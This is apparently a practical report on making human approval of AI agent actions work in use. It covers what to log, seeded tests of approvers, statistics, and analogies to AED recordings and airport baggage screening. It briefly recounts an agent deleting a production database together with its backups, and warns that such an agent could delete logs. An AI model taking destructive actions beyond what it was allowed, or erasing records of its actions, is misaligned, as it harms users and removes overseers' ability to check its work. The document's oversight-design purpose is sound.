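| Permission in the original request is enough | Logging in to a site the user named, uploading or moving files |

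Confirmation remains the central tier. Watch mode is not one of the tiers, and the user now takes over a few actions that an agent might have declined. The November 2026 version of OpenAI's guide still recommends keeping users in control of purchases, sending data and destructive changes.

ChatGPT users can now partly decide which actions need their approval. OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT* lists settings that make ChatGPT always ask, let it read without asking, or let it take low-risk actions without asking. Under the last setting, it may still ask about higher-risk actions or deny them.

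Requiring the user to supervise, as watch mode does, would defeat the purpose of an agent that works while its user is asleep. For dots, OpenAI wrote a separate confirmation policy and adapted Auto-review to check their actions. It tested this reviewer on six kinds of artificial cases, including destructive actions, unapproved spending and private data sent to the wrong people. The reviewer did slightly worse when it was unclear whether the user had authorised the action. In those cases it makes sense to interrupt the user, who knows what they meant and can usually answer in a sentence.

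## Check that the step works in use

An approval screen looks the same whether the person using it reads every request or presses "approve" out of habit. An organisation can find out which is happening by recording each decision properly and occasionally planting requests it knows are wrong.

### What an AED's recording makes possible

An AED stores the heart's signal, the result of each rhythm analysis and the time of each shock. *Resuscitation with an AED* (Bak, Blom and colleagues, 2020) describes one such recording. Nine seconds after the analysis began, the device found a shockable rhythm and started to charge. The rescuer gave the shock seven seconds after being instructed to. The rhythm returned to normal immediately, and chest compressions began eight seconds later.

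A doctor can judge each part of this rescue separately. The signal before the shock shows that the advice was right, the times show that the rescuer acted quickly, and the signal afterwards shows that the shock worked. If no shock had followed, the recording would show whether the device had failed to advise one or the rescuer had failed to deliver it. The error counts from the Dutch recordings depended on this distinction.

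Many recordings are much less useful. *Insufficient quality of public automated external defibrillator recordings* reports that only 182 recordings were recovered from 258 patients in the Paris area, which left nothing to examine for 76 patients (29%). The devices came from 12 manufacturers, and reading them required 16 different programs.

Nearly all the recordings contained an interpretable heart signal, but only 43% of those included a curve of the electrical resistance across the chest, which can reveal chest compressions or other movement during the analysis. The date was accurate in 68% of recordings and the time in 48%. Because of such gaps, the researchers could not analyse about half of the inappropriate decisions, so they could not tell whether to improve the algorithm or the rescuers' training.

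A company that logs only an agent's commands would have the same problem. If the agent deleted a database, the company would know which command did it, but not whether the approver had ignored a clear warning or never seen one.

Records also have to last long enough. Bak and colleagues point out that an AED's recording is lost when somebody uses the device again. Anthropic discovered Claude's false murder tip 72 days after the model sent it, so a company that deletes its logs after 30 days could be unable to investigate a similar case.

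### What to log when a person approves an AI action

| What the log should contain | What a reviewer can work out from it |
|---|---|
| The exact action, including the files or accounts it affects | Whether the action was right |
| The text and warnings on the approver's screen | Whether the approver could have known |
| Who or what decided: a named person, a saved rule or an automated reviewer | Whether anybody checked the action |
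| When the request appeared and when the answer came | Whether there was time to read it |
| How many requests the person had already answered that session | Whether tiredness may have played a part |
| The permissions in force at the time | Why the agent did or didn't have to ask |
| The reason for any refusal | Whether the refusal lost a correct action |
| Whether the action ran, and its result | Whether a refusal really stopped it, and what harm an approval did |

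Claude Code can already log much of this. According to *Monitoring*, Anthropic's guide for companies that use the software, it logs whether each action was accepted or rejected and where the decision came from. It can also measure how long the agent waited for an answer, and it gives each action an identifier that links the decision to the result.

By default, though, the log leaves out the text of the commands. A company that keeps this setting can count its approvals but can't judge whether any of them were right. If it logs the text, it should restrict who can read the log, because commands sometimes contain passwords. It should also store the log where the agent can't change it. PocketOS's agent deleted the backups along with the database, and an agent with that much access could delete the log too.

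Claude Code uses a single label, "config", for decisions it makes without a prompt, and this log doesn't show whether a saved rule, a company policy or something else allowed the action. No person looked at these actions at the time, so they don't belong in a human approval rate. The log also records a prompt that the user dismissed without answering as a rejection, which lowers the approval rate even though the user may only have been busy.

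### What approval times and rejection rates can show

*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way for banks to use such logs. The paper is a working draft from a group around MLCommons, a non-profit that develops tests for AI. It places each agent in a tier by how much it does alone. In one tier, a person approves every material action. In the next, the agent handles the whole task and asks for help only when it is uncertain or meets a defined hazard.

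An agent's tier depends on how people use the approval step as well as on the agent's settings. If the log shows that people accept proposals reflexively, Hsu and colleagues would move the agent into the more autonomous tier, even though its software still requires approval. A bank's risk committee would then correctly treat it as an agent that mostly acts alone.

The UK's data protection regulator, the ICO, has taken a similar view of decisions about people. Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision making* (2019) quotes its warning that decisions may legally count as solely automated if reviewers routinely agree with an AI system and can't demonstrate that they have genuinely assessed its output. Burges Salmon's *Automated decision making ICO consults on new guidance following DUAA reforms* summarises more recent draft guidance, which requires human involvement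 to be active and not a "token gesture", and requires the reviewer to be able to change the outcome before it takes effect.

Hsu and colleagues list several measures that could distinguish real approval from the reflexive kind:

| Measure | What it can show | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|
| Approval time | That some answers came too fast for anyone to have read the request | That a slow answer was a careful one |
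| Edit rate | That people engage with what the agent proposes | That they notice dangerous errors as well as clumsy wording |
| Rejection rate | That people sometimes refuse | That they refuse the right requests |
| Sampled review of past decisions | Which errors got through and which correct actions people refused | Much about rare errors, unless the sample is very large |
| Seeded tests | The catch rate for the dangers in the tests | How often real dangers occur, or how people handle other kinds |

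A high approval rate does not by itself show whether a reviewer catches dangerous requests. Suppose ten of 10,000 requests are dangerous. One reviewer refuses all ten, along with 290 harmless requests. Another refuses 300 requests at random and on average catches fewer than one of the ten. Both approve 97% of requests, the same share as Claude Code's users.

Approval times are a little more informative. Reading a 60-word request takes about 15 seconds at an ordinary pace, so a person who approves it after two seconds hasn't read it, although an experienced engineer may recognise a familiar command at a glance. A long time is harder to interpret, because the person may have been away from their desk. It helps to compare the same person's times across different requests. Someone who approves the deletion of a production database as quickly as a routine test is probably not weighing the consequences.

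In a sampled review, a colleague with more time re-examines some past decisions. If one approval in 1,000 is dangerous, a random sample of 200 approvals has only an 18% chance of including a dangerous one, so the company should sample deletions, payments and other high-stakes actions more heavily. It should also sample refusals to find out how many correct actions the approvers wrongly blocked.

Hsu and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has established which approval times or catch rates should move an agent from one tier to another. They also leave open whether a person's results in seeded tests predict how they handle unusual cases in real work. Airport security offers some evidence on this.

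### Whether test results predict real performance

At many airports, software adds stored images of bombs, guns and knives to X-rays of real bags, usually 1% to 4% of them, and records whether the screener reports the item. Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025), in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, studied about 1.2 million of these tests, which 728 screeners at a European airport took over four years. They compared the results with 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to get real prohibited items past the checkpoint.

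Screeners who did better on the projected images also did better in the covert tests. The odds of passing a covert test rose by nearly half with each standard deviation increase in a screener's image score. But screeners caught 79% of the items in the covert tests, a lower rate than on the projected images. The projected images were therefore good for comparing screeners, but the results overstated how many real threats the screeners would find.

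Spotting a gun in an X-ray is a different task from judging an AI agent's command, so the result may not carry over. Still, a company would be unwise to assume that its staff catch real dangers more often than planted ones.

### How to plant a dangerous request safely

Anthropic's seeded test was safe because the software changed only the text of the prompt. In live work, there is a real request behind the planted one, so the software should discard the person's answer to the planted request and then show the real one. If it applied that answer to the real request, refusing the fake deletion would block a harmless command, and approving it would release a command that the person had never read. Similarly, when a fake item is projected onto a bag's X-ray image at an airport, the screener has to examine the bag again without it.

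The software should also tell people immediately after a test that it was a test. Otherwise, someone who rejects a test request to delete the customer database may wake the security team, and someone who approves it may believe that the data is gone. Airport screeners get this feedback at once, but Buser and colleagues mention a risk that screeners may wrongly assume a bag is safe once they know it contains no projected item.

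Unconvincing tests measure the wrong skill. Riz à Porta and colleagues (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, had 51 screeners rate 600 projected images. They judged that 34% looked artificial or showed an implausible scenario, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. People who learn to recognise such images may start looking for fakes instead of weapons. A test request to wipe a payroll database during work on a website's fonts would be just as easy to spot. Designers can avoid this by basing tests on the agent's real mistakes and replacing the tests regularly. The airport screeners' scores rose over the four years, and Buser and colleagues couldn't tell how much of the rise came from skill and how much from familiarity with the images.

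Some of the planted requests should be unusual but harmless. If every planted request is dangerous, a person who refuses everything gets a perfect score. The airport data had this limitation because they covered hits and misses but not false alarms.

Staff should know that the company runs tests, but not when. Both this knowledge and the tests themselves may make them more alert. People find rare targets harder to detect, so airports use projected images partly to keep screeners in practice. If one request in 1,000 is dangerous and the company plants a dangerous one in every 100, staff will see about 11 dangerous-looking requests per 1,000 instead of one. The catch rate measured this way applies to people who expect to be tested, and it may fall if the tests stop. Even people who expect a test can be inattentive. Anthropic's testers expected an evaluation and still missed 86% of the dangerous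 commands.

### How many tests are enough

The number of tests needed to estimate a catch rate is:

n = 1.96² × c × (1 − c) ÷ e²

Here c is the expected catch rate, e is the acceptable margin of error, and 1.96 is the figure for 95% confidence. To measure a catch rate of about 13.6% to within five percentage points:

n = 3.84 × 0.136 × 0.864 ÷ 0.05² = about 181

Suppose a company runs 181 tests and its staff catch 25, or 14%. The true catch rate is probably between 9% and 19%. In the earlier example, where one action in 1,000 was wrong and each prompt cost $0.20, the step would then break even if a wrong action cost between about $1,050 and $2,200. If a wrong action would cost the company $50,000, it should keep the prompt and needs no more tests. If a wrong action would cost $1,500, the result doesn't show whether the prompt is worth keeping.

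A team of 20 engineers who each answer 40 prompts a day, with one test in every 100 prompts, would complete 181 tests in about 23 working days. Each engineer would have had only about nine tests by then, too few to judge anyone individually, because an engineer who normally catches 60% of dangerous requests would catch three or fewer out of nine about one time in ten.

Buser and colleagues found that each screener needed roughly 100 tests before 70% of the variation in scores reflected real differences between people. They recommend at least 80% if the results have consequences for the individual, which took 159 to 324 tests, depending on the period. At the engineers' rate, even 100 tests would take about a year. The company should therefore use the results to judge the approval step, not to discipline staff. Hsu and colleagues also call for protection against punitive use. Similarly, Dutch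 researchers who collect AED recordings usually pass criticism to resuscitation instructors in general terms rather than to the individual rescuer.

For a step that should almost never fail, such as a two-person check on large payments, a company can instead count tests without a miss. If the true miss rate were 5%, the chance of getting through 59 tests without one would be:

0.95⁵⁹ = 4.8%

If 59 tests in a row produce no misses, they show with 95% confidence that the miss rate is below 5%. A company willing to accept one miss needs 93 tests for the same result. It has to choose the number beforehand, because anyone who keeps testing until the results look good will eventually pass.

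### Separate early and late results

A single average can hide the decline in attention during a session. In Anthropic's test, the catch rate fell from 17% to 5%. If a company had the same decline, with four-fifths of its seeded tests early in the session and four-fifths of its real requests late, it would measure a catch rate of about 15% when the true rate was about 7%.

The software should therefore place tests at random points and record how many requests the person has already answered. To have an 80% chance of detecting a drop from 17% to 5%, the company needs about 106 early tests and 106 late ones. The company should test the same people early and late, which Anthropic did not do in its test.

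### What to change when the step is failing

| Sign of failure | Likely cause | Response |
|---|---|---|
| People catch planted requests early in a session but miss them later | Too many requests | Send fewer requests to each person |
| People miss them from the start and can't explain what the action would have done | The request lacks information | Show the consequence and the files or accounts affected |
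| People understand the requests but add almost nothing to an automated reviewer's catches | They know nothing that the reviewer doesn't | Let the automated reviewer decide routine cases |
| Most actions run under saved rules, or people switch the prompts off | Permissions are too broad, often because there were too many prompts | Narrow the permissions and cut needless prompts |
| Refusals and delays cost more than the catches save | The step blocks too much useful work | Use a veto step, or remove the step |

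Some of these responses have side effects that the company should measure. In the experiment by Hossain and colleagues, the display that helped people stop the largest number of unsafe requests also led them to refuse more of the harmless ones. A company that tracks only the catch rate would miss the extra refusals.

Narrower permissions work poorly if each user has to write them. Among the first 94 people Yan analysed, the share of the assistant's unrequested actions that people stopped was 25 percentage points lower for those who set their own rules than for those who were asked to approve each action. Somebody who knows the company's systems should set the limits. Banning broad rules without also reducing the prompts may not help, because Zhong and colleagues conclude that excessive and uninformative prompts drive people to choose "always allow". Anthropic reports that 62% of Claude Code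 users had at some point turned off permission checks or told the software not to ask again about commands.

The company needs new tests after any of these changes, because results from the old prompt don't apply to the new one. It also needs them when the agent gets a new model or new tools. In Hsu and colleagues' two worked examples, the evidence expires after a month, or sooner if the model, tools or controls change materially.

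A low catch rate alone isn't a reason to remove the step. If the step still costs more than it saves after the company has improved it, the company should remove it, but only once something else limits the damage, such as a tested backup or a block on the most dangerous commands. Keeping a prompt that doesn't work can also be dangerous, because a manager who believes that someone checks every deletion has less reason to pay for the backup.
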